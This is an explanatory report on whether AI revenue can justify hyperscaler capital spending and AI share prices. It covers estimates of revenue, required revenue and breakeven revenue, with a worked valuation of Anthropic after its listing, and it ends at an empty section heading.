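# Can future revenue justify AI share prices and AI capital spending, and how soon must it arrive?

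## AI spending, AI revenue and what a share price stands for

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, technology companies have spent more each year on specialised chips for artificial intelligence (AI), the buildings that house them, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Much of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook), the chief "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centres. Investors have bid up the shares of these companies and their suppliers, above all the chip designer Nvidia. These investors expect customers eventually to pay enough for AI to cover the cost and leave a profit. Whether customers will do so, and soon enough, is now a central dispute in financial markets.

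### Who pays whom

Azeem Azhar, founder of the research newsletter Exponential View, divides the industry into four layers in The Intangible Economy's *Full Transcript* of an interview with him. The top layer is applications, the products people use, such as ChatGPT or the coding tool Cursor. The second is foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and others develop and also sell directly to businesses. These models run on computers in the third layer, hosting, which is made up of the cloud arms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and younger specialists such as CoreWeave ("neoclouds"). The bottom layer is chips. A company can operate in several layers. For example, OpenAI sells both an application and access to its models, and Google has a business in all four.

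Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of Exponential View's research, follows $100 that a customer pays to Cursor. Cursor pays about $60 of it to Anthropic or OpenAI for the use of their models, and the model developer pays about $30 of that to a cloud company for computing. Each company truthfully reports what it received, so their revenues add up to about $190, although the customer paid only $100. An analyst can remove the double counting by adding up only what each company keeps after paying its supplier: about $40 for Cursor, $30 for the model developer and $30 for the cloud company.

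Real accounts are more complicated than this, partly because companies record the same kind of sale differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that when a customer buys models through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its cut. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's than it would under a common rule. AI companies also pay cloud companies under revenue-sharing deals; The Decoder reported that OpenAI owes Microsoft a 20% share through 2030. And computing capacity can be sold twice before it reaches a user. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found that CoreWeave got 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which then resold the capacity as its own AI service.

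Adding chip sales to cloud revenue would count the same money twice. A cloud company buys a chip once and rents it out for years, so the sale is part of the industry's spending, which customers gradually repay through the rent. *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, by the economist Brad DeLong, cites Exponential View's figure of $30 billion for customer payments in the first quarter of 2026. Application makers kept $2.5 billion of this, model developers $5 billion and data-centre operators $22.5 billion. In the same quarter, Nvidia received $81.6 billion for its chips, and other chip designers received about $15 billion. Customers' payments could not have covered these purchases, so the rest had to come from the buyers' other businesses, lenders or shareholders.

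### What the hyperscalers spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results, put the four hyperscalers' capex at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their combined guidance (the companies' own forecasts) for the whole year was $720 to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

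The table shows this spending beside each company's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex. The quarterly cash figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the same results. The companies do not all define these items the same way, so the totals are approximate.

| Billions of dollars | Capex, Q3 2026 | Capex guidance, 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
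|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 | −26.1 |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's capex in the quarter, and part of any cloud company's spending would have happened anyway. Business Engineer, which also counts neoclouds, puts the 2026 total at about $848 billion, with $535 billion of that above the trend from before the AI boom. Dubach attributes $400 to $500 billion of a $690 billion total to AI. Both estimates put AI's share at very roughly two thirds, and both depend on a guess about what the companies would have spent without AI.

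Capital spending has abruptly reduced free cash flow. Meta's operations brought in about $32.8 billion in cash in the third quarter and it spent $34.9 billion on capex, which produced the shortfall in the table. The four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell to $62 billion, from $209 billion a year before, by Fitzgerald's count. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Some of the fall has other causes, since Alphabet was also building up stock of the chips it sells to others and paid a European fine of $5.2 billion.

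Capital spending reduces profit more gradually than cash flow because of depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, the years for which it earns enough to be worth running. Alphabet said that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally writes off over six years, and the rest on data centres, with lives of seven to forty years. If all $51.4 billion had gone on such infrastructure, the servers and networking equipment would have cost about $33 billion. That would reduce cash flow by the full amount at once, but profit by about $5.6 billion a year for six years.

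A data centre takes cash during construction and returns it, if at all, over many years, so negative free cash flow does not by itself show that an investment has failed. A healthy profit does not show success either, because most of the cost has yet to be deducted from profit. Dividing a year's AI revenue by that year's capex does not give the return on that spending, which is meant to produce revenue over many years.

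The companies expect to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in total, and 王 reports that the industry expects $1.3 trillion.

### What customers pay

Estimates of AI revenue vary greatly, mostly because they measure different things. Dubach compared widely cited figures published in 2025 and found the largest 40 times the smallest. The largest, $1.478 trillion from the research firm Gartner, included the full price of any device with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter added $1,200. The smallest, $37 billion from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, included only what US businesses deliberately spent on generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images). Among newer figures, IDC's *AI Is Ready. Enterprises Are Not. Vendors Need to Fix It* (2026) projects $409 billion of IT spending on AI in 2026. The forecaster Omdia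 expects AI software revenue above $200 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Software Revenue to Top $200 Billion in 2026, Omdia Forecasts*. Neither amount is what end customers pay for generative AI.

Exponential View's estimate comes closest to that. Its researchers assessed about a thousand companies, built financial models of the largest ones, removed payments that one company passes to another, and checked the result against chip purchases and data-centre capacity. Azhar put total revenue outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. At June's rate, a year's revenue would be $175 billion.

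Those two numbers differ because one is earned revenue and the other is run-rate revenue. Earned revenue is what companies took in over a period. Run-rate revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a year, so it is larger for a fast-growing business. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye. Had it grown at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI would have earned only about $24 billion in those twelve months. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of G each year, the run rate is ln G / (1 − 1/G) times the past year's revenue. Exponential View's ratio of 1.6 therefore implies that the market was growing about 2.8-fold a year. A run rate is a fair measure of present demand, but companies will earn that much over the next year only if sales hold up. OpenAI's sales did hold up in the following months.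 Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which is also a rate of $40 billion a year.

Exponential View's total overstates customer demand because it includes what OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers pay cloud companies to train new models, even when that money comes from investors rather than customers. Including these training payments probably helps to explain why hosting companies keep 75% of the total in DeLong's figures and 82% in Business Engineer's for the same quarter, but only $30 of the $100 in the Cursor example. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's latest survey, gives the firm's estimate of spending on model development as $102.5 billion a year.

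Menlo's headline figure excludes that spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, estimates that businesses were spending $177 billion a year on using AI by September, up from $33 billion a year earlier. This is again a run rate, and it excludes consumers. There are two reasons for caution. The survey behind this worldwide total reached nearly 400 decision-makers, all in the United States, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, whose prospects look better because of the figure.

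Dubach's floor is a stricter estimate. He counted only revenue that companies had reported in regulatory filings or that executives had stated in dollars, removed the overlaps, and reached $63 to $73 billion for business AI as of May 2026. This excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then private and whose revenue figures came from outside estimates and executives' remarks, so it is far too low as a measure of the whole market. It is better suited to a lender who wants to know which revenue is certain.

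A reasonable working figure for AI revenue in late 2026 is a run rate of around $200 billion a year. You and Bye, citing Exponential View, put the market at about the same level in August. Revenue over the preceding twelve months is well below that, and some of the total is investors' money.

### What a share price stands for

A share is a claim on part of whatever cash a company will produce for its owners. Cash that arrives later is worth less today, because the owner must wait for it and may never receive it. The yearly return that investors demand for the wait and the risk is the cost of capital, written r. At 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. Applying this to every future year gives the discounted cash flow formula:

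V = FCF₁/(1+r) + FCF₂/(1+r)² + … + FCF_T/(1+r)^T + TV/(1+r)^T

Here FCF_t is free cash flow in year t, and T is the last year the analyst forecasts individually. TV, the terminal value, represents all cash flows after year T. If cash flow grows at a constant rate g from then on, TV = FCF_T × (1+g)/(r−g). V divided by the number of shares gives the value of one share.

Take a company that is building data centres. It loses $20 billion of cash in the first year, breaks even in the second and produces $40 billion in the third, after which its cash flow grows 4% a year. With a cost of capital of 9%, the terminal value is 40 × 1.04/0.05 = $832 billion. Discounting gives:

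V = −18.3 + 0 + 30.9 + 642.5 = about $655 billion

About 98% of the value comes from payments after the third year, so small changes in the assumptions change it a lot. Raising the cost of capital to 10% cuts V to $533 billion. If the $40 billion arrives one year late, after another year of zero, V falls by $56 billion to $599 billion, even though every later payment is the same size.

This is why share prices can move so far on a quarter's news. Chittum reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October 2026, erasing about $500 billion of market value. The company had just announced that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its search business had grown 12% where analysts expected 15%, and investors feared that AI would take business from search. A single quarter's cash flow is far less than $500 billion, so the fall reflected a change in investors' view of many later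 years, or in the return they wanted for waiting.

### Usefulness, recovery and price

Arguments about AI investment often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether AI is useful, whether companies will recover what they spend on it, and whether their shares are fairly priced.

AI can be useful without repaying the spending on it, because its users may keep most of the benefit. Business Engineer cites research from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that put the gain to US consumers from generative AI at about $14 billion a month beyond what they pay, and none of that gain goes towards repaying a data centre. Companies recover their spending only if customers pay enough over the life of the equipment to cover its purchase, its running costs and a return on the capital. A share price is fair if it matches V, which is a harder test than recovery. Suppose the company in the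 example reaches $30 billion of free cash flow in its third year instead of $40 billion. It still earns back its $20 billion outlay many times over, but its value is $487 billion, and an investor who paid $655 billion for it has lost about a quarter of the money.

Analysts give three main answers. Sceptics think the industry has overbuilt and its shares are overpriced. They argue that revenue is small relative to spending, chips age quickly, and investors are counting on someone else to pay more for their shares later, which is roughly what economists mean by a bubble. Optimists reply that revenue is growing faster than in any earlier wave of computing and that customers want more capacity than exists, a claim Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, repeated in October. Others find overpricing only in parts of the industry, such as companies that borrow heavily or have many close competitors.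 Business Engineer is closest to this last group and expects any fall in prices to happen one layer of the industry at a time.

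## How much revenue the capital spending requires

Whether companies will recover their spending on AI is partly a matter of arithmetic. Required revenue is what end customers must pay for the industry to recover a given amount of capital expenditure. The simplest version is a division:

R = K / m

K is the capital expenditure, and m is the share of each customer dollar that remains for the owner of the equipment after other costs, such as electricity, staff and the money that application makers and model developers keep. If a data centre costs $100 million and half of each dollar remains for its owner, customers must pay $200 million before the owner recovers its money. Payments between companies do not add to R.

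### David Cahn's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who starts from Nvidia's sales. Cahn, in *AI's $200B Question*, took three steps in September 2023:

1. Take the run-rate revenue from Nvidia's AI chips, then about $50 billion a year.
2. Double it to $100 billion, because every dollar of chips needs roughly another dollar to run them in a data centre.
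3. Double it again to $200 billion, so that the companies using the chips to serve customers keep a margin of 50%.

The $200 billion was the revenue that one year's chips would have to bring in over their lifetimes. This figure included no profit for the cloud companies. Cahn repeated the calculation in June 2024 in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*, and twice more since. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) gives the full series, which the table extends to November.

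| Billions of dollars | Nvidia run rate | Cost of data centres | Required lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| November 2026 (new calculation) | 430 | 861 | 1,722 |

The run rates for 2025 and July 2026 are Cahn's results divided by four. The last row applies his method to newer data, so the figure is not his own. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. That is $430 billion a year, which gives a revenue requirement of about $1.7 trillion. The previous quarter's revenue of $89.0 billion (Nvidia, 2026) gives $1.4 trillion.

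Cahn uses Nvidia's fourth-quarter forecast rather than its latest result. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts that forecast at $130 billion for all products, in a quarter with an extra week. If data centres keep their 93% share of sales, the required revenue is about $1.8 trillion after correcting for the extra week.

Cahn has kept multiplying by four but has changed what the four represents. In 2023 he described the non-chip half of the cost as energy. In 2024 it was energy, buildings and backup generators, and in 2026 it is the capital expenditure that does not go on chips. These costs differ because a company pays for electricity every year out of revenue but pays for a building in advance. The 50% margin at first went to the chip's end user alone, but the hyperscaler and the AI product company now share it.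 Cahn also reaches the same $1.5 trillion by starting with the hyperscalers' data-centre spending in 2026, which most forecasts put at around $750 billion, and doubling it for the margin.

### What the $1.5 trillion measures

Journalists have often misread these figures. Fernholz, in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, gave $1.5 trillion as Cahn's number for AI infrastructure spending in 2026. That spending is about $750 billion, and $1.5 trillion is what customers must pay over the life of the equipment it buys. Two headlines, TechSpot's *Big Tech needs to generate $600 billion in annual revenue* and Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*, presented the 2024 lifetime figure as a yearly one. If the equipment lasts five years, $1.5 trillion over its life averages $300 billion a year.

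Cahn also estimates that everything built since ChatGPT appeared must earn roughly $3 trillion in revenue over its lifetime. This rounds the sum of his four estimates, $3.14 trillion. He concedes that the total should strictly be based on Nvidia's sales over each twelve months, not on run rates. Whatever customers have already paid counts towards the total.

Cahn's own early comparisons encouraged the confusion between lifetime and yearly revenue. In 2023 he assumed that the large technology companies and OpenAI would together earn about $70 billion a year from AI, subtracted that one year's revenue from the $200 billion lifetime requirement, and found a gap of more than $125 billion "for each year of CapEx at today's levels". This subtraction is valid only if the industry spends the same amount every year for as long as the equipment lasts. If equipment lasts five years, five generations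 are then in use at once, each needing a fifth of its lifetime revenue that year, so the yearly requirement equals one generation's lifetime requirement. Spending has instead risen steeply, so the requirement in any year so far has been smaller than the headline number.

### Adding a cost of capital

Cahn's arithmetic leaves out the cost of capital. The standard way to include it is to find the level yearly payment A that repays K over n years at a cost of capital r. The value today of n such payments is A × (1 − (1+r)^−n) / r. Setting this equal to K and solving for A gives:

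A = K × r / (1 − (1+r)^−n)

If the cost of capital is 10% and the assets last five years, recovering the investment and covering its cost of capital takes 26.4% of the amount invested each year. For $750 billion of capital spending, that is about $198 billion a year.

Payments of $198 billion a year for five years repay the owners' $750 billion with a 10% annual return. In the first year, the return raises the balance owed to $825 billion, and the payment reduces it to $627 billion. The balance then falls to $492 billion after the second year, $343 billion after the third, $180 billion after the fourth and zero after the fifth. The calculation assumes that the companies spend all the money at the start, that revenue begins at once and stays level, and that the equipment is worthless at the end.

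The $198 billion a year is what must remain after running costs. If half of what customers pay remains, they must pay about $396 billion a year, or $1.98 trillion over the five years, which is nearly a third more than Cahn's $1.5 trillion. At the same margin, Cahn's $300 billion a year leaves the owners $150 billion a year, so over five years they get back exactly their $750 billion and earn no return. To earn a 10% return from revenue of $300 billion a year, they would have to keep two thirds of it.

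The revenue requirement depends less on the assumed 10% return than one might expect. At 5%, roughly what the largest companies pay to borrow, it is $346 billion a year, and at 15% it is $447 billion. The calculation still needs to include a return, because S&P Global (2026) found that past capital-spending cycles tended to turn when the return on the next investment no longer exceeded the cost of financing it. Lenders are also supplying more of the money. JPMorgan expects debt to finance $4.1 trillion of AI construction through 2030, according to Estrada's *What bubble?* (2026), and interest on that debt will be due whether or not customers have arrived.

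### Overlapping vintages

A vintage is all the capacity that the industry buys in one year. The $396 billion pays for a single vintage, and the companies will buy another next year. If they spend $750 billion every year on the same terms, the yearly requirement grows as the vintages accumulate:

| Vintages at work | Required revenue, billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 396 |
| 2 | 791 |
| 3 | 1,187 |
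| 4 | 1,583 |
| 5 | 1,979 |

From then on, one vintage of equipment retires each year as another arrives, so the requirement stays at about $2 trillion a year. AI revenue is now running at around $200 billion a year, about half of what the 2026 vintage alone requires, and it must also cover the equipment bought in earlier years.

The assumption that spending stays level is cautious, because forecasts have it rising. Estrada reports that JPMorgan expects hyperscaler capex above $1.1 trillion in 2027. That would add $580 billion a year to the required revenue, bringing the total for the 2026 and 2027 vintages to nearly $1 trillion a year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia also forecasts faster spending, and according to secwatch.observer's summary, the company's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390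 billion in a quarter. S&P Global reports that the consensus among stock analysts is a further $5.3 trillion of hyperscaler capex by 2030. If that money buys five vintages, all of them for AI, they will need about $2.8 trillion of revenue a year once they are all running.

These larger sums depend on purchases that nobody has made yet. If revenue disappoints, the companies can buy less in 2028 and 2029, and the requirement will stop rising, but they will still have to cover the cost of the equipment they already own. The industry therefore needs to find the $2 trillion only if it keeps spending at the present pace.

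### Why other estimates differ

Other widely quoted estimates run from $180 billion to $6 trillion a year. Most of that spread comes from how much spending they include and what they assume about the equipment's life, the share of revenue left to cover capital costs, and the return on capital.

JPMorgan estimated that the AI investments it had modelled through 2030 would need $650 billion a year in revenue to earn a 10% return, which looks much easier to reach than $2 trillion. The bank's research report of 10 November 2025, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*, says that the revenue would have to continue "into perpetuity". *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns* puts those investments at more than $5 trillion over five years. Aliaga (2026), in *How is AI being monetized?*, a note for the bank's asset-management arm, took the figure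 from the same report but presented it as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments", equal to $35 a month from every iPhone user.

JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on $5 trillion of AI capital spending requires $650 billion of revenue a year. The return alone takes $500 billion a year forever, which leaves $150 billion for electricity, staff and all other costs, and nothing to replace chips that wear out. Even if data centres cost nothing to run, $650 billion a year would take about 15 years to repay the $5 trillion with a 10% return. JPMorgan may have had long-lived buildings and power plants in mind, but chips will not last that long. If the assets last five years and half of revenue is left for capital, the required revenue is $2.6 trillion a year, four times JPMorgan's figure. Assuming a five-year life instead of an endless one multiplies the requirement by about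 2.6, and the lower share of revenue left for capital multiplies it by a further 1.5. JPMorgan has since raised its spending estimate to $5.5 trillion, which by its own method would raise the required revenue to about $700 billion a year.

In *The 12x Bet on AI*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) estimated a lower revenue requirement of $180 billion a year, mainly because he counted less spending. He started with one year of AI capex by the four hyperscalers and Oracle, $431 billion. Depreciation over five years is $86 billion a year, and interest at 5% adds $22 billion. He divided the total of $108 billion by a gross margin of 60%. Interest should shrink as the companies repay the debt, so using a level annual payment at 5% would lower the requirement to $166 billion. Assuming a 10% return and a 50% share of revenue for capital would instead raise it to $227 billion. The same assumptions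 gave the earlier estimate of $396 billion, which covered more spending.

Tunguz's use of the margin is more doubtful. Gross margin is normally the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, including depreciation. At a 60% gross margin, costs are 40% of revenue, so costs of $108 billion would imply revenue of about $270 billion. Dividing by 0.60, as Tunguz does, is right only if the 60% is what remains before the company pays for its equipment. The two readings give the same answer at a 50% margin, so the problem doesn't affect Cahn's doubling.

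In *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), the consultancy Bain estimated that meeting the world's demand for computing capacity by 2030 would require about $500 billion of capex a year. Using a rule of thumb for the ratio of capex to revenue that cloud companies can sustain, it estimated that this spending would need $2 trillion of annual revenue. Even if companies moved all their in-house computing to the cloud and reinvested the savings they expect from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, annual revenue would be $800 billion short.

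Bain's rule amounts to four dollars of yearly revenue for every dollar of yearly capex. The capital-recovery calculation gives 2.6 dollars if spending is the same every year and half of what customers pay remains for capital. The two agree if only a third remains, which is plausible because cloud companies have large costs besides equipment. But the rule describes companies whose spending and revenue grow roughly together. When capex doubles in a year, the matching revenue is due over the following years.

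A year later, Bain applied the same ratio to a larger spending forecast. It now expects capex of as much as $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, which would require $6 trillion in revenue, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). McGeever (2026) noted in *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* that the $6 trillion is a requirement, not a sales forecast, and that Bain expects the uses it can identify today to bring in $1.2 to $1.8 trillion a year. Bain's requirement tripled between 2025 and 2026 only because its spending forecast rose.

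An academic model lies between these extremes. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes research at Columbia Business School that covers nearly $9 trillion of American investment from 2025 to 2032 and allows for developers cancelling or shrinking some projects. At the low end, the podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, asked only that $400 billion of capital spending bring in revenue of $400 billion over its lifetime, which leaves nothing for running costs or a return.

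To make the estimates comparable, the table divides each yearly revenue requirement by the spending it has to support. For Cahn, it spreads $1.5 trillion over five years. For Bain, it assumes that five annual vintages of capital are in use at the same time.

| Estimate | Spending covered | Required revenue a year | Revenue per dollar of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2025 | Over $5 trillion, to 2030 | $650 billion | $0.13 |
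| Columbia Business School, 2026 | Nearly $9 trillion, 2025–2032 | $3.55 trillion | $0.39 |
| Cahn, 2026 | $750 billion, one year | $300 billion | $0.40 |
| Tunguz, 2026 | $431 billion, one year | $180 billion | $0.42 |
| Capital recovery at 10% | $750 billion, one year | $396 billion | $0.53 |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion, every year | $2 trillion | $0.80 |

The estimates mostly agree once they are expressed as annual revenue per dollar of capital spending. Apart from JPMorgan's and Bain's, they lie between about 40 and 53 cents. Five years of spending at $750 billion a year total $3.75 trillion, which at those rates requires $1.5 to $2 trillion of revenue a year. JPMorgan's low figure deserves less weight because it depends on the assumption that equipment never wears out.

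### How well the premises hold

Cahn's shortcut assumes that Nvidia receives half the cost of a data centre. *Does AI datacenter capex make financial sense?*, by Balancier Capital, uses a Morgan Stanley breakdown in which chips are about 41% of the capex. That share would raise Cahn's first multiplier from 2 to 2.4, but it leaves out the networking equipment that Nvidia also sells, so Nvidia's true share is higher. Alphabet's 65% share for servers and networking suggests a lower limit of about 1.5, which would apply if Nvidia supplied all of that equipment for a typical data centre. These two multipliers put the November requirement between $1.3 trillion and $2.1 trillion. Cahn expects his shortcut to underestimate the true figure by more in future, because memory prices are rising and more companies are using chips that Nvidia does not make.

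Cahn's second route doubles hyperscaler capex, which includes spending that is not for AI and leaves out everyone else who builds data centres. If AI's share of the $750 billion is about two thirds, the requirement with five vintages falls from $2 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year. But hyperscale customers accounted for only $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales, according to secwatch.observer's summary. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so the close agreement between Cahn's two routes is partly luck and confirms less than it seems to.

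The share left for capital may be the weakest premise, since it depends on who sells to whom. In Business Engineer's Cursor example, the cloud company's share was only 30%, and it still had to pay for electricity from that. At 30%, one $750 billion vintage requires $660 billion a year, and five require $3.3 trillion a year. When a model developer sells directly to the customer, the cloud company's share in the same example is half, which matches Cahn's assumption before running costs. Competition could lower the share further. In the 2024 essay, Cahn argued that computing by the hour is becoming a commodity, and that in businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, competition almost always pushes prices down towards the running cost, as it did for airlines. Scarce capacity has the opposite effect, and the hyperscalers say capacity is scarce now.

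Applying a single useful life to all the spending overstates the annual cost of the parts that last longer. In Futurism's *Cloud Burn*, the investor Harris Kupperman divides a data centre into chips that become obsolete in a few years, connecting systems that need replacing after about ten, and a building that lasts much longer. If 65% of the $750 billion buys equipment that lasts five years and the rest buys buildings that last twenty, the revenue required for one vintage falls from $396 billion to $319 billion a year, and for five vintages to $1.6 trillion. Chips that last only three years would raise the requirement, from $180 billion to $276 billion on Tunguz's figures.

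The last premise, that the money must come from selling AI, is only partly true, because much of the equipment serves the companies that own it. Meta uses it to choose posts and target advertisements, Google uses it to answer searches, and all of them use it to write software. Tunguz notes that his calculation leaves such uses out, although they bring in money through existing products. Spending on them does not need separate AI revenue, so it is a mistake to compare the whole industry's capex with sales of chatbots and model access alone. If a quarter of the equipment serves its owners, the $2 trillion that AI customers must pay falls to $1.5 trillion. An owner also keeps more of each extra dollar its own products earn, because no application maker or model developer takes a share.

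A company that buys equipment for its own use must still gain enough extra revenue or save enough in costs to repay it, compared with what would have happened without the equipment. This is hard to measure because some of the spending may only protect sales that a rival would have taken. The midpoint of Meta's forecast for 2026 capital spending is $140 billion. To recover that over five years with a 10% annual return, Meta would need $37 billion a year after running costs. Five consecutive years of such spending would together require $185 billion a year. In the third quarter, Meta's whole business generated operating cash at an annual rate of $131 billion.

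## How much revenue the share prices require

Breakeven revenue is the future annual revenue that would make today's share price fair, given assumed margins and cost of capital. It is calculated from the share price, whereas required revenue is calculated from what companies have spent on equipment. If a company's shares double, its breakeven revenue doubles too, but the revenue required by a $100 million data centre it already owns stays the same.

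Required revenue also covers the whole industry and is needed from the time the equipment starts running, whereas breakeven revenue is what one company must take in during a single year, often a decade away.

### From a price to a revenue

The discounting that turns future cash into a present value also works in reverse. At a 10% cost of capital, $100 today must become $259 in ten years. In the same way, a company whose shares are worth V in total today must be worth V(1+r)^T after T years. By then the company should have matured, and an analyst can value it as a multiple of its yearly profit. This is the terminal multiple. Profit is revenue times the profit margin, so:

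R_T = V(1+r)^T / (margin × terminal multiple)

In August 2026, investors expected Anthropic to list its shares at a value of about $2 trillion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, calculated how much revenue the company would need to justify that value. Assuming a 10% cost of capital and after-tax operating profit equal to 30% of revenue, he found that Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue a year if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen.

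Damodaran did not state the multiple, but it follows from his other numbers. At 10% a year, $2 trillion grows to $5.19 trillion in ten years. Revenue of $1.2 trillion at a 30% margin gives a profit of $360 billion, and $5.19 trillion is 14.4 times that. Montgomery Investment Management's *A value investor's framework for AI* infers about 14.5 in the same way. At a 10% cost of capital, a company is worth 14.4 times its profit if it can pay out all of that profit and the profit grows by just under 3% a year forever. Damodaran therefore pictures Anthropic in 2036 as a very profitable but slow-growing company.

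Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a run rate of $68 billion a year. To reach $1.2 trillion a year within ten years, its revenue would have to grow by 33% annually, almost eighteenfold in total. Over fifteen years, the required growth rate falls to 25%, but the revenue needed at the end is much larger because investors have waited longer.

The formula leaves out any cash the company produces or uses before year T. This matters for Anthropic, which had $114 billion of cash before its listing (Damodaran 2026, *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*) and raised about $118 billion more in November. The formula is accurate if Anthropic spends all of that on growth and pays its shareholders nothing until the market matures. That is a reasonable guess, because Anthropic has committed to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. If it has to sell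 more shares before then, today's shareholders will own a smaller part of the company, and breakeven revenue will be higher.

### The price at which Anthropic listed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The company had first proposed a price of $70 to $78 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The final price valued it at about $1.49 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), well below the $2 trillion that investors had expected in the summer.

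That valuation depends on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found 13.09 billion shares outstanding in the filing of 10 November, and 15.93 billion after adding employees' options and stock units, which are promises of future shares. At $83 a share, these counts give valuations of $1.09 trillion and $1.32 trillion. The $1.49 trillion valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it includes every share that existing promises could create, and it implies about 18 billion shares. Anthropic enlarged the offering after 10 November, which explains about 0.3 billion of the gap between 15.93 billion and 18 billion. Convertible notes, which can turn into shares, may explain some of the rest. The fully diluted count is the right one here because holders of options and notes will share in any future profit. Counting only the 13.09 billion outstanding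 shares would make breakeven revenue in ten years look like $650 billion instead of $890 billion.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026) and closed at $119.68 in early December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). The table applies Damodaran's August assumptions to each price, with 18 billion shares and growth rates that start from the $68 billion run rate.

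| Share price | Value of the company | Breakeven revenue in 10 years | Growth a year | Breakeven revenue in 15 years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (listing) | $1.49 trillion | $0.89 trillion | 29% | $1.44 trillion | 23% |
| $97 (first day's close) | $1.74 trillion | $1.05 trillion | 31% | $1.68 trillion | 24% |
| $111 (August's expected value) | $2.00 trillion | $1.20 trillion | 33% | $1.93 trillion | 25% |
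| $119.68 (early December) | $2.15 trillion | $1.29 trillion | 34% | $2.08 trillion | 26% |

The shares rose 44% in about two weeks, but the ten-year growth rate needed to support their price rose only from 29% to 34%. Small changes in the growth investors expect over the next decade can therefore justify large changes in price.

Damodaran also valued Anthropic directly by forecasting its revenue. 王 reports that the result was $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the company's value when it listed three weeks later. Damodaran expected revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27% to 28%. His best case for that year's revenue was $1.5 trillion and his worst was $200 billion. With the August assumptions for everything else, the company would be worth about $2.5 trillion today, or $139 a share, in the best case and about $330 billion, or $19 a share, in the worst. The December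 price is much closer to the best-case value than to the worst-case value.

Most buyers probably did not make such a calculation. In October, Damodaran predicted that investors would price Anthropic by comparing it with other companies on measures such as run-rate revenue. Among those companies, Palantir trades at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and Cloudflare at 41.6 times, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and will be a little over $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third. At 41.6 times that, Anthropic would be worth about $2.1 trillion, close to its December value. The comparison helps predict what other buyers will pay, but it is evidence of fair value only if the other companies are fairly priced.

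### Which assumption matters most

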